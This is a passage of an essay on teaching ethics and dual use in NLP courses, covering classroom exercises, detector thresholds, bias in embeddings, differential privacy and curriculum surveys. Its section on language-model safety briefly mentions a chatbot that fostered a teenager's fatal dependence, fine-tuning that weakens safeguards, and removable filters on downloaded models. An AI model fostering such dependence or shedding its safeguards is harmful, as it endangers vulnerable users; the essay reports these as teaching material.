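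Teachers can be just as unprepared. The contributors wrote that computer scientists have no training in connecting such questions to a system of values. One teacher whom Klassen and Fiesler interviewed wanted a separate primer on ethical, social and political issues for whoever runs the exercise. The contributors advised teachers to set ground rules and admit at the start that they don't have all the answers, but noted that this could frustrate students.

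### Students whom the topic exposes

Some topics affect students personally. A student in the session on the classifier may be gay and not out to anyone there. Another may come from a country where the future they are asked to imagine already exists. Neil Ernst, who used the Writers Room at the University of Victoria in Canada, worried that asking students to imagine secret police with facial recognition could traumatise someone whose own police already had it.

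The notes recommend offering students several ways to take part, such as writing privately to the teacher or posting in an online forum, which gives them some distance. They also recommend providing sources of support before students have to ask. Value scenarios protect writers in another way, by letting them speak through a character. Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues had homeless young people write value scenarios about mobile phones and personal safety, and the participants controlled what they revealed and how.

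The tutorial's ground rules are less helpful on this point. They include confidentiality, but also the instruction to "experience discomfort", which suits a confident student but not one who is hiding something. Assigning sides protects students in a debate about a mental health app, where the worry is that an opinion may be unpopular, but in a debate about the classifier it could force a gay student to argue for a program that would reveal who is gay. For this case the teacher should let students choose their roles and never ask anyone to speak from personal experience.

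### Too gloomy?

Students at the University of Washington who read the original paper on value scenarios complained about its tone. One called its two stories "awfully pessimistic" and thought that if every scenario were this gloomy, nobody would make a decision. Another found them "aggressively cynical" and suggested adding a brighter version of each story, so that people could compare the two and judge which elements were most likely.

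The paper argues that the scenarios are deliberately dark because discussions of new technology tend to be too optimistic and need a counterweight. Nathan and colleagues call such stories "design noir". *Black Mirror Pedagogy* also uses dystopian stories to encourage a sceptical attitude to technology. One of the Washington students gave some support for this approach by comparing the scenarios to Apple's AirTag, a tracking device that works well for finding lost belongings but that stalkers can also use to follow people.

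Others want more hopeful stories. In *Impossible Dreaming*, Houlden and Veletsianos (2022) argue that fiction about the future of education should rely less on pessimistic visions. Several teachers in Klassen and Fiesler's interviews wanted more time for the Light Mirror part. Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) have since used the Writers Room in workshops that drew on Afrofuturism, a tradition that imagines Black futures through art and fiction. Participants criticised existing systems and invented alternatives they would want to live with.

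The students have a point about dual use in particular, because the learning outcome is to argue both sides and a class that writes only dark stories practises just one. The dark version should probably come first, because students who begin with the benefits may never consider the harm. But a story of either kind makes its events seem likelier than they are, so the class also needs to analyse it. The group that wrote about Daniel and Marta could mark which events depend on the student publishing the classifier, and which would have happened anyway because an advertising firm could have built its own.

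## How are students taught to design systems that do less harm?

Once a class has worked out whom a system could hurt, students have to decide what to change in it. Bender and colleagues included this step as the second half of their 2020 proposal on dual use, but offered no general method. They wrote that each project needs its own thought about the people it affects, and they advised teachers to have students ask questions rather than treat ethics as a checklist. Students can still practise a fairly small set of techniques. Most are decisions that anyone who builds a language tool makes, often without noticing, and the tutorial's depression detector involves nearly all of them.

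### Is a wrong answer worse than none?

Hovy and Spruit suggest that anyone whose program guesses facts about people ask, "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" If a program guesses age wrongly and emails someone retirement congratulations on their 30th birthday, they will be puzzled or amused. The same error rate would be much more serious in a program that guesses religion or sexual orientation. With suitable data, a builder can turn the first program into the second just by changing what it predicts.

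If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, students can add a label for unclear cases, so that the program doesn't have to put everyone in one class or the other. Most classifiers also give each case a confidence score between 0 and 1, so students can choose a threshold and have the program answer only when the score is above it.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a threshold. Suppose 10,000 people use an app that looks for signs of depression in their posts, and 500 of them are depressed. With a low threshold, the detector flags 90% of the depressed users (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of the others (its specificity). With a high threshold, the sensitivity is 60% and the specificity is 99%.

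| Invented example: 10,000 users | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed users flagged, out of 500 | 450 | 300 |
| Depressed users missed | 50 | 200 |
| Other users flagged, out of 9,500 | 950 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 76% |

Although the detector is "90% accurate", two out of three of its flags are wrong because most of the people it checks don't belong to the group it looks for, as with the classifier for sexual orientation. With the high threshold, three out of four flags are right, but 200 depressed people get no help from the app.

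The better threshold depends on what the app does next. If it privately shows the user a page about where to find help, a false alarm is a minor annoyance and the low threshold is better. If it emails somebody else, as Samaritans Radar did, a false alarm spreads something untrue about the user, so the designer should use at least the high threshold. Students could also use both. In this example, 1,005 users score between the two thresholds and 150 of them, about 15%, are depressed, which is three times the share among all users. The app could treat these cases as unclear and just ask the users how they are.

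Students can make this judgement explicit by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as missing one depressed person. If that number is c, the total harm is 950 + 50c with the low threshold and 95 + 200c with the high one. The two are equal when c is 5.7, so a student who chooses a higher value of c should use the low threshold.

By the same reasoning, the system should flag a user whose probability of depression is above 1/(1 + c), where c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 9% if a miss is ten times as bad. The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities, so students have to check that about a fifth of the people who score 0.2 are depressed. The formula does not determine c, and people who have lived with depression can probably estimate it better than the class can.

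### The same detector in an insurer's hands

The tutorial's participants listed raising insurance premiums among the possible uses of a depression classifier, according to the notes on the ACL Wiki. Suppose an insurer runs the classifier on the posts of the same 10,000 people and refuses to cover anyone the classifier flags. With the low threshold, the insurer refuses 1,400 people, 950 of whom are not depressed. With the high threshold, it refuses 395 people, 300 of whom are depressed.

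The high threshold reduces the number of refusals, but it also makes the detector more useful to the insurer, which now turns away only 95 healthy customers instead of 950. A perfect detector would suit the insurer best, and all 500 depressed people would lose cover. If the insurer has its own copy of the program, it can also set any threshold.

Thresholds and weights reduce the harm caused by wrong predictions, but the insurer can also do harm with correct ones. Preventing malicious reuse, or unwelcome uses like the insurer's, therefore means controlling who can run the program and on whom. A teacher could extend the role play between an insurance company and someone it rejected because of a wrong prediction by adding a rejected applicant whom the detector classified correctly, and who therefore can't complain of an error.

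There are several ways to release a model, though students often discuss release as a yes-or-no choice. Publishing the trained model makes it permanently available to everyone. Running it as an online service lets the operator cut off abusers, but collects sensitive posts in one place. If a depression detector runs on the user's phone, reads only that user's posts and shows the result to nobody else, an insurer would have to ask applicants for their results. Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives people time to look for abuse. The tutorial's participants would also have students ask who can access the app, whether the people whose data trained it consented, and whether the app should have to report depression it detects.

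In another version of their slides, Bender and colleagues have one group build a detector of personal attributes and another group try to break it. The class then decides whether to release it. The learning outcome is that students can devise responsible ways to address dual use, which is more demanding than arguing both sides.

Before they write any code, students may also find a reason not to build the detector. In the course that Nissim and colleagues teach, students label the emotions in a set of texts, then ask whether they agreed and whether detecting emotions is feasible. The tutorial's participants suggested doing the same with depression. Raw agreement can be misleading here, because two students who each marked a random 5% of the posts as depressed would agree on about 90% of them. If careful readers agree no more often than chance, the labels don't measure depression, and changing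 the detector's threshold can't fix that. Students who see ethics as separate from their technical work may find this the easiest argument to accept.

### Whose language is in the data

A system may make more errors for some groups than for others. Hovy and Spruit cite studies from 2015 in which NLP models were significantly less accurate for young people and ethnic minorities, whose language differed from the training data. In the tutorial's in-class exercise on bias, students pick an application and find out whose language such systems are usually trained on, and when and how it was recorded. They then imagine who will use the system, how it will fail for people who speak or write differently, and how those failures will affect them.

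A depression detector trained on an English-language support forum would learn from people who already describe themselves as depressed. It might wrongly flag a teenager who jokes about death with friends and miss a man who writes only that he can't sleep. The best remedy is to collect data from the people who will use the app.

If the data are only unbalanced, students can try downsampling, which means discarding part of the larger group. In an invented dataset of 8,000 posts by women and 2,000 by men, they would discard 6,000 of the women's posts at random. They could instead keep everything and count each post by a man four times, but this magnifies any oddities in the smaller sample. Neither method helps a group that is missing from the data or corrects biased labels. One contributor to the ACL Wiki notes pointed out that Black and Indigenous students are diagnosed at much higher rates,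 and asked whether an app would repeat the pattern.

Documentation tells the next user about these limits. Nissim and colleagues name two formats as best practice. A data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describes who produced the language in a data set, in what situation, and who labelled it. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, and how well it works for different groups. The depression detector's card might state that it was developed on forum posts by British adults, has not been tested on teenagers, and is not for use in insurance or hiring. A careful school would learn from the card that the detector is unsuitable for its pupils, but the card would not stop an insurer from using it.

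To show students why documentation matters, Nissim and colleagues had one student type up the conversation during a lecture. The class then discussed whether the transcript was data, and whether it belonged to the speakers, the typist or the teachers who had asked for it. Students noticed that the typist's choices about where to put line breaks and exclamation marks were not neutral.

### Measuring bias in restaurant reviews

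In the tutorial's project on bias, students build a program that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative and check whether it treats cuisines differently. The project follows *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a notebook that Robyn Speer published on the ConceptNet blog in July 2017. Speer had noticed that Mexican restaurants were getting lower scores for no good reason.

The program relies on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Students download a popular set of embeddings called GloVe, made from web pages, and a standard list of positive and negative words. They train a simple classifier to predict from a word's numbers whether it is positive or negative, and it is right for 95% of words it hasn't seen. The program scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

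"Let's go get Italian food" gets a sentiment score of 2.04, but the score falls to 1.41 when "Italian" is replaced with "Chinese" and to 0.39 with "Mexican". "My name is Emily" scores 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scores −0.47. The list of positive and negative words contained no cuisines or first names, so the differences come from how people write about these groups online.

Speer then used lists of first names typical of four ethnic groups in the United States to measure the problem. The metric was the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so lower is better. Speer repeated the experiment with two other sets of embeddings.

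| Embeddings | Accuracy on sentiment words | Bias between groups of names (F) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, Speer's own, with some bias removed | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The evidence for this is a little weaker than the table suggests. The test skips words that are missing from a set of embeddings, so the three accuracy figures may cover slightly different words. The remaining bias is also statistically significant. But students can see for themselves that reducing bias doesn't have to make a system worse.

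In the notebook, Speer also tests one of the remedies that students learn for uncertain answers, an extra label for neutral words, since names and cuisines shouldn't have a sentiment. Adding 800 neutral words gave much the same results. Thresholds can hide the problem. In *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (ConceptNet blog, August 2017), Speer reported trying Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity". The sentence about Italian food scored 9% and the one about Mexican food 29%. Speer later added to the post that the online demo now gave lower scores across the board and labelled anything below a threshold "not toxic", although the model was fundamentally the same. Perspective's team blamed the scores of some names on how the system handles words outside its vocabulary, but "Mexican" is not a rare word.

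The exercise is easy to adapt. Someone teaching an undergraduate data science course rewrote it in R for notstatschat's *How to write a racist AI in R without really trying* (2018). The tutorial's participants noted that most such examples come from the United States and Britain, so teachers elsewhere may need their own lists of names. They also warned that saying "of course we don't want such issues" can alienate students who have never thought about the subject.

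### Adding noise to a search engine

The privacy exercises are about protecting the people whose words are in the data. In the shorter one, students get five messages and a classifier that has learned word frequencies from part of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. They have to decide whether each message was in the training data. If a message contains a word that the classifier never counted, it can't have been. If it contains a very rare word that the classifier did count, it probably was.

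Random noise removes this certainty. For the longer project, students build a small search engine on an inverted index, a table that lists which documents contain each word and how often. They add random whole numbers from a two-sided geometric distribution and study how the results change. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, give the probability that the noise Z equals a whole number z:

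Pr[Z = z] = (1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|z|

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the level of privacy. If α is 0.5, the noise is 0 a third of the time, and +1 and −1 each come up a sixth of the time. One person's record can change a count of people by at most one, so any published figure is at most twice as likely with that person in the data as without. This kind of guarantee is called differential privacy. If α is 0.9, the limit falls from twice as likely to 1.11 times as likely. That protects people much better, but the average size of the noise rises from 1.3 to 9.5.

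If students add noise with α at 0.5 to every count in the index, including the zeros, a document that mentions "bankruptcy" once will have a count of zero or less a third of the time, and the search will miss it. A document that never mentions the word will also get a positive count a third of the time. If five of 10,000 documents contain the word, a search would return more than 3,300 wrong results. Students could require a count of at least five, which would cut the wrong results to about 200, but the search would then miss 96% of documents that mention the word once. A document that uses a word 40 times would be almost unaffected.

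The systematic change that students are asked about in the exercise is therefore that rare words are the worst affected, and the words of small communities are often rare. The tutorial's participants proposed a related task in which students add noise to a poll of two groups that differ in size and in their answers. An error of one or two hardly matters in a count of 1,000, but it can make a count of four useless.

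Ghosh and colleagues proved that for a single count this noise is the best possible at a given level of privacy, whatever people use the count for, as long as they interpret it sensibly. The proof doesn't cover a whole search engine. Someone whose diary is in the collection affects thousands of counts, and the guarantee for each count doesn't extend to the whole diary. Students should work out what their noise protects before they call the engine private.

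### Safety of large language models

Many NLP students now adapt a large language model instead of training a classifier from scratch, and courses have added sessions on making these models safe. The University of Washington's *NLP and LMs* (2026) and the University of Chicago's 2026 course each include one. The University of Edinburgh's *ATNLP* teaches safety and security together and covers ethics in a separate session. Although the techniques are new, many of the decisions resemble those about the depression detector.

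In the spring 2026 lecture *Safety, Alignment, and Red-Teaming* at Boston University, students consider how a model should respond when a user asks for the symptoms of depression. It could refuse, answer with a disclaimer, add a crisis line number, or just answer. Refusing protects a few people but keeps basic health information from many others, and some users find the crisis number patronising. This is the same trade-off as in setting a threshold, except that the model's training determines what it refuses, so students have no single number to adjust. In a later activity, groups choose a product, such as a medical symptom checker or a tutor for middle school students, and decide what it should refuse and what they would test.

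The lecture also covers the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. Students look at design choices such as the lack of time limits and crisis detection. The lecturer believes different choices could have changed the outcome. This is plausible, but a lawsuit over the death was settled in January 2026, so no court ruled on the question.

Another Boston University lecture, from *AI Safety and Policy* (Mueller, 2026), teaches students that removing one kind of bias from a model can often amplify another. It also covers unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something, such as a copyrighted book or dangerous knowledge. Reversing the training on the unwanted text is unstable and damages the model's other output. Making the model less likely to produce the name "Harry Potter" isn't enough, because it can still discuss the other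 characters. Students therefore learn to measure both how badly the model does on what it should forget and how well it still does on everything else. Unlearning could also make models safer to release, because anyone who downloads a model can remove an external filter but would find it harder to restore missing knowledge.

In *LLM safety*, a Saarland University seminar, Du (2025) assigned a paper on how further training can weaken a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it. Students could easily cause this harm themselves, because further training on a small data set is a common class project.

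In UC Berkeley's 2024 lecture *Ethics & Safety for NLP*, guest speaker Olya Gurevich argued that AI safety problems are often quality problems. The depression detector's false alarms are one example, but any improvement in its quality would also benefit an insurer.

### When AI writes the code

Language models have also changed the work students do. *From Code-Centric to Concept-Centric* (Al-Khalifa, 2026) describes an NLP course at King Saud University in autumn 2025 in which 19 students had language models write the code for seven labs. Working code counted for 20% of the marks, a log of the students' prompts for 30%, and written answers to questions about the concepts for 50%.

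If an AI model writes the program, it also makes design decisions that the student may never see. Speer's notebook shows how this happens even without AI. Speer deliberately takes the easiest option at every step, and the classifier's printed settings include "class_weight=None", which means that both kinds of error count equally. A student who asks an AI model for a depression classifier and accepts the result could end up with a threshold, a weighting of errors and a data set they didn't choose. The student still has to decide what to predict, whose language to use, how bad each error is, who may run the program, and whether to build it at all. Students now spend less time on that last decision, because they no longer spend weeks writing code, when they might have second thoughts.

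Al-Khalifa's marking scheme could easily cover these decisions, but the example questions are technical, such as which of four classifiers performed best and why. A teacher could add a question about which threshold the program used and who its errors would harm. Students rated the course highly, but the study had no comparison group, and Al-Khalifa can't rule out that language models wrote some of the answers. Some students struggled to check the AI's output. Al-Khalifa sees a dilemma, because students need basic knowledge to check the code and have traditionally gained that knowledge by writing code themselves.

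Pasting depressed people's posts into a commercial chatbot for help with code would also reveal the posts to another company. Teachers at the University of Latvia consider processing sensitive data on one's own computers an essential skill, in a paper collected by Aßenmacher, Biester and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the Seventh Workshop on Teaching Natural Language Processing (TeachNLP 2026)*.

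### What one designer can do

Hovy and Spruit offered technical remedies for errors and for unrepresentative data, but doubted that individual researchers could do much about dual-use problems. The insurer example supports them, since no threshold makes the detector safe for an insurer to use. But they were perhaps too pessimistic about what a designer can do to prevent misuse of a particular system. A student who keeps the detector on users' phones, or never publishes it, makes it much harder for an insurer to use that detector. The student still can't stop the insurer from commissioning another, and building one is easier now that AI can write the code.

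One person can't entirely prevent inadvertent harm. Speer's less biased embeddings were free to download in 2017. Years later, Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* reported strong biases between foods in a sentiment model that people had downloaded more than 3.7 million times in a month. Speer had corrected an older type of embedding, so whoever builds a new kind of model has to look for the bias again.

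Some teachers tell students to look beyond design. Yoder (2026), in *Social factors, bias and ethics in NLP*, ends a class at the University of Pittsburgh by asking students to consider whose interests a system serves and to push for more accountability to all its users. Mueller tells students that the risks are both engineering and policy problems. For a depression detector, the policy problem is whether insurers may use its predictions at all.

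## Where does ethics fit in an NLP degree?

Teachers have tried covering ethics in a single seminar, a ready-made unit for introductory courses, short units inside technical courses, a compulsory ethics section in project reports, and a separate course. The shorter forms are easier to give to every student, but the longer ones allow more practice. A class can argue over a classifier in an hour, while building a depression detector and letting other students attack it takes weeks, which degree programmes can rarely spare.

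### A single afternoon

Karën Fort's seminar, in which small groups explain a newspaper article to the class, takes two and a half to three hours. In *Teaching Ethics in Natural Language Processing*, Fort (2022) reports running it in Grenoble, Tours, Nancy, Paris and Malta, either as a one-off or to open a longer course. Ten groups need two hours and 20 minutes for the reading, presentations and questions, so the format suits a class of 30 to 40 but not a large lecture course.

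The articles cover subjects such as the carbon footprint of training a model, the people who label data for AI systems, and the wrongful arrests of three men. Two bear directly on dual use. One is about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist remarks, and the other is about the sale of location data on visitors to abortion clinics. But each student studies one article and hears about the others for five minutes, so most of the class gets only a brief look at misuse. If a group's analysis is shallow, Fort asks what happened technically, how people could avoid it and who made the decisions. Fort claims only that an hour is enough to start students thinking.

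Teachers who don't want to design a class themselves can use a ready-made unit. *A Crash Course on Ethics for Natural Language Processing* (Friedrich and Zesch, 2021) provides slides with extensive comments, discussion questions and exercises, all free to copy and adapt. Friedrich and Zesch wrote the unit for introductory NLP courses, which nearly every NLP student takes, after noticing that many teachers were open to the subject but might not feel they knew enough about it.

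Because the unit has to fit into an introductory course, it treats everything briefly. The 55 slides of Friedrich and Zesch's *A Crash Course on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* include two ethical theories, European data protection law, privacy, fairness and about a dozen slides on bias. Only one slide covers dual use. It pairs good uses with bad ones, such as hate speech detection that could also be used for censorship, and has students suggest more examples. It also has them consider whether people who publish software on GitHub, a site for sharing code, should mention possible malicious uses in the file that introduces it. Students often publish their own code, so they could spend an hour on this question alone.

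Friedrich and Zesch admit that teachers could use the slides to "check off" the topic without deeper engagement. They believe a good starting point will lead teachers and students to read more, but they offer no data to support this. The risk seems considerable for dual use, because a teacher can get through one slide in five minutes and truthfully say that the course covers dual use.

### Ethics inside technical courses

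In embedded ethics, students discuss an ethical problem in the course where they learn the technique that raises it. The best-known programme is Harvard's. According to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), 14 courses took part in the pilot between spring 2017 and spring 2018. Students in a course on networks discussed Facebook, fake news and censorship, and students in a course on programming languages discussed verifiably ethical software. Ethics specialists and computer scientists design the ethics units together.

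Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, proposes a way to teach ethics in theory courses without a specialist. After proving a theorem, the teacher asks a question or two about its consequences, and the class discusses them for 10 to 15 minutes. One of the paper's examples would also work in an NLP course. A content filter made of simple search patterns can't recognise structures that nest to any depth, such as brackets within brackets, so the choice of pattern language affects which messages the filter wrongly blocks and which it misses. Students design a filter and then work out what it can't catch. An NLP teacher could raise dual use by asking what a censor would do with the same filter.

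Dougherty also suggests returning to one real system throughout the term, so the teacher doesn't have to explain the background each time. A depression detector would suit an NLP course. When students learn to collect data, they could discuss consent, and when they learn to measure accuracy, they could discuss how an insurer might use the detector. The two discussions take half an hour in total, but everyone on the course takes part.

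### An ethics section in every report

Many NLP courses end with a project, and the teacher can require students to discuss its ethical implications in their report, much as some conferences require of researchers. Goetze (2023), in *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education*, suggests structuring this discussion by having students fill in a model card or a "nutrition label" for their data. This takes no class time, and students have to think about a system they built themselves.

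Goetze objects that students write the section without having been taught ethics, and may conclude that it is an extra on top of the real work. Students who have never practised foreseeing misuse will probably write that their system "could be misused" and say no more. They could also have a language model write the section. An hour of teaching beforehand would help. In the Groningen ethics course, for example, students read the ethics statements in published papers and check them against the Responsible NLP Research Checklist, which the ACL's reviewing system uses. Students who have done this should find it easier to notice when their own statement lacks substance.

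### Six weeks in Groningen

The University of Groningen in the Netherlands has offered a stand-alone course on ethics in NLP every year since 2021/22, at the end of the final year of a bachelor's degree in information science. Nissim and colleagues report 28 to 36 contact hours over six weeks, with a two-hour lecture and a two-hour seminar each week. These weekly classes total 24 hours, so the remaining hours are presumably for the final project.

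The course starts with current debates on ethics in NLP and the values behind AI research. In the second week, students look at problems specific to language and at the ACL's ethical practices. The third week covers bias, including how to measure it in languages other than English. The fourth is about applications, with a seminar on dual use, stakeholders and sensational reporting. The fifth week deals with data, from ownership to the crowdworkers who label it, and the sixth with how researchers evaluate their systems and report the results.

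Dual use shares one seminar with two other topics, although the lectures also touch on the dual nature of technology. Even a course of this length may give dual use no more time than a determined teacher could find in an introductory course. The advantage of such a course is that students do three weeks of related work before they reach dual use, and can return to it in their project.

In one of the compulsory but ungraded weekly assignments, students compare views on a much-debated NLP topic and explain it to people outside the field. This teaches them to be wary of exaggerated claims, which also matters for dual use because students who overrate a system will overrate its dangers. Every assignment includes some preparation for the final project, which Nissim and colleagues have changed several times.

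In the first year, groups of students interviewed experienced NLP researchers, including Fort, Hovy, Schofield and Tsvetkov. Most of the interviewees were members of the ACL's ethics committee. The students began drafting questions in the first week and revised them repeatedly. One group asked how researchers would feel if their publicly funded work ended up in a robot dog patrolling Shanghai or the border between the United States and Mexico. It also asked whether stricter guidelines might scare researchers away from legitimate topics.

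In 2022/23 and 2023/24, students instead gave 30 to 40 minute presentations to high school classes, some at their own former schools. They first rehearsed in front of the whole course so that the teachers could correct mistakes. One student reported learning more from preparing the presentation than from three years of the degree, partly out of fear of being unprepared in front of a former computer science teacher. This is one enthusiastic remark from an informal conversation, but it fits the rationale that people learn a subject better when they have to teach it.

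Since 2024/25, students have made materials that other people can use, including card games, an illustrated book for primary school children, a podcast about Meta's use of people's data, and a website where visitors build a chatbot on a limited budget and see what they give up by choosing cheap data.

Nissim and colleagues have also taught the course in Italy. At the University of Pavia, master's students in linguistics had 36 hours of classes over six days, with morning lectures and afternoon labs. At the University of Turin, it was part of a broader course for master's students in language technology and digital humanities, who had two three-hour classes a week for six weeks. Both groups needed extra teaching on how language models work. In 2023/24 there was no time to visit schools, so the students presented to each other.

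The course contents transferred well, but Nissim taught in both places as a visitor on a fellowship. The Italian versions therefore show that the course suits students with different backgrounds, but are weaker evidence of whether other teachers could run it from the materials.

### Other separate courses

Several American universities started earlier. The ACL wiki page *Ethics in NLP* lists Bender's course at the University of Washington from 2017 and Ryan Georgi's there from 2018. It also lists *Computational Ethics for NLP*, which Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black taught at Carnegie Mellon every year from 2018 to 2020. The page has 16 entries, some on machine learning in general, and stops at 2020.

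Teachers have continued to start courses on ethics in NLP. Tang's *Ethics, Bias & NLP* (summer 2026) describes a course at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf in which students read research papers on bias, inclusion, environmental and human costs, privacy and governance. They write a paragraph of reflection on some papers and a page on others, and discuss them through posters, debates, role play and mind maps. Most of the learning outcomes concern reading and discussing research. The description doesn't list dual use as a theme, though a teacher could easily include it in the sessions on the dangers of language models.

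A separate course reaches only those who enrol unless the department makes it compulsory. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a course on topics such as fairness and transparency that all master's students in AI at the University of Amsterdam must take. A compulsory course lets every student study ethics in depth, but it takes hours from the rest of the degree.

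| Form | Class time | Students it reaches | Room for dual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort's seminar | 2.5 to 3 hours | One class at a time | One or two of the articles |
| Ready-made unit | A lecture plus exercises | Everyone in an introductory course | One slide, which the teacher can expand |
| Embedded ethics | 10 minutes to a class session per course | Everyone in the courses that take part | Whatever the technique suggests |
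| Section in project reports | None | Everyone who does a project | The student's own system, without teaching |
| Stand-alone course | 28 to 36 hours in Groningen | Those who enrol, or everyone if compulsory | Part of one week in six |

The easiest way to give every NLP student the practice in anticipating harm that Bender and colleagues wanted is probably to teach one full session in the introductory course and then require an ethics section in the project report, where students apply what they practised. A separate course is better for students who want to go further, but if it comes at the end of the degree, as in Groningen, students have already built most of their projects.

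### How common is it?

Estimates of how many computing students learn any ethics vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes* (Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 61 universities in 23 European countries in early 2020. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published requirements of 250 bachelor's programmes in 33 countries. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) used a random sample of 100 programmes in the United States because most earlier counts left out smaller American colleges. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how Canadian and American computer science students look for jobs, also checked the requirements at the universities most of them attended.

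| Source | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stavrakakis and colleagues | The university teaches some computer ethics | 64% |
| Weichert and colleagues | The degree requires a separate ethics course | 33% |
| Barkhuff and Zegura | The degree requires ethics in any form | 55% |
| *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* | The degree requires a separate ethics course | 56% |

The European figure is probably too high, since only 40% of the universities that received the questionnaire answered it, and those that teach ethics had more reason to. Weichert and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the requirements themselves, but they left out embedded ethics and drew their sample from highly ranked and research-intensive universities. Highly ranked universities in the United States were less likely to require a course. Among US universities in the world's top 200, those that required one had an average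 rank of 120, while those that offered none averaged 65. The job-search study had an unusual sample, because almost all of its students' universities required ethics in some form. Barkhuff and Zegura's 55% is therefore the best estimate for the United States. In Germany, Große-Bölting, Scheppach and Mühling examined the module handbooks of 67 universities for *The Place of Ethics in Computer Science Education* and also found a lack of ethics.

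Where universities do teach ethics, they don't spend long on it. Of the 39 European universities that taught some, two-thirds gave it ten hours or less per semester, and just under half gave it five or less. Only seven gave it more than 20 hours, as Groningen does.

None of these studies counted NLP courses separately, and no published count seems to cover classes on dual use. The European survey comes closest. Among the universities that taught ethics, 54% did so in an area that combined NLP with human-computer interaction and visualisation. That is about 21 of the 61 universities, or a third, and some of them may have taught ethics only in the other two subjects. In 2015, Fort and Couillault asked NLP researchers about ethics classes of any kind.

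Evidence from neighbouring courses suggests that few NLP courses cover ethics. Dougherty cites a 2019 study in which only 12% of technical machine learning courses contained any ethics. For *Educating the Next Generation of Ethical AI Practitioners*, Kenney and Antón (2025) asked 11 teachers of AI-related courses at the Georgia Institute of Technology whether they covered privacy. They started from a list of courses that included advanced NLP and conversational AI. All 11 teachers replied, and only one course had any real focus on privacy, in a single lecture. Privacy is probably easier to fit into a technical course than dual use.

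Courses devoted to the ethics of technology have different priorities too. In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020) analysed syllabi and found that law and policy ranked first, followed by privacy and surveillance, philosophy, and inequality and human rights, with AI and algorithms fifth. Teachers may well discuss misuse under several of these topics, so students could hear about dual use even if few syllabi mention it.

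### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

The main international guidelines for computing degrees are *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They list "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" among the areas of knowledge a degree should cover. Weichert and colleagues report that the guidelines recommend combining separate ethics courses, ethics teaching within other courses, and final-year projects. ACM's *Ethics in CS Education*, a text from the same project, states that students need "intentional and consistent opportunities" to develop the relevant skills throughout their degree.

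This supports the mixture of forms that suits NLP, but a department can follow the guidelines without any ethics in its NLP course. The same is true of the requirements of ABET, which accredits computing degrees in the United States. ABET requires graduates to be able to take legal and ethical principles into account, but doesn't require a course. Accreditation still seems to matter, since Barkhuff and Zegura found it to be a major driver of ethics requirements.

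The guidelines also concern undergraduate degrees, whereas many students first specialise in NLP during a master's. According to a Georgia Tech article about Barkhuff's research, master's programmes may lack ethics teaching partly because some staff think that undergraduate courses cover it well enough or that nobody should teach it, and partly because staff often don't know what their graduate students have already learned. Separate ethics courses partly fill the gap. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) analyses 24 syllabi on fairness and ethics, 18 of them at graduate level, but the syllabi came from appeals and online searches, so the ratio is weak evidence about courses in general.

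### Full syllabuses and unprepared teachers

Of the 22 European universities that taught no ethics, 73% cited a lack of time, 73% a lack of available staff and 50% a lack of expertise. Only 14% agreed that they left it out because it was unimportant. The sample is small, though, and "no time" can be a polite way of saying that other topics matter more. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2022), a survey of nearly 140 teachers, mostly at American universities, found more open doubts, with 40% agreeing that ethics takes students' attention away from core computing courses.

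Dougherty replies that every technical course is crowded, and that machine learning and software engineering have still made room for ethics. On this view, a 15-minute discussion after a proof doesn't displace the proof. But by the 2019 count, most machine learning teachers had not made room, and 15 minutes always displaces something, even if only a worked example. The better argument is that some ethical questions also teach the technical material. Students who choose a threshold for a depression detector learn what sensitivity and specificity are, so the teacher loses little by using that example instead of a neutral one.

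Teachers who feel unqualified have a more serious problem, since good slides won't help them answer students' questions. Dougherty replies that the teacher only has to ask the question, because the students do the reasoning, and that students benefit from seeing a teacher raise a question without claiming to know the answer. This works for a short discussion of whether to release a program, but a teacher with no relevant knowledge may not notice when students get facts wrong, for example by assuming that nobody would use a slang classifier for censorship.

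There is also no standard textbook. Nissim and colleagues assembled their course from research papers, journalism, blog posts, podcasts and documentaries, including *Coded Bias*, a film about discriminatory algorithms, and Netflix's *History of Swear Words*. They see this variety as an advantage, because much of the debate about NLP happens outside academic journals and students learn to address a wider audience. Kenney and Antón also had to compile their own readings because they found no suitable textbook on engineering privacy into AI systems. A teacher with a week to prepare will find compiling readings discouraging, and the readings go out of date quickly.

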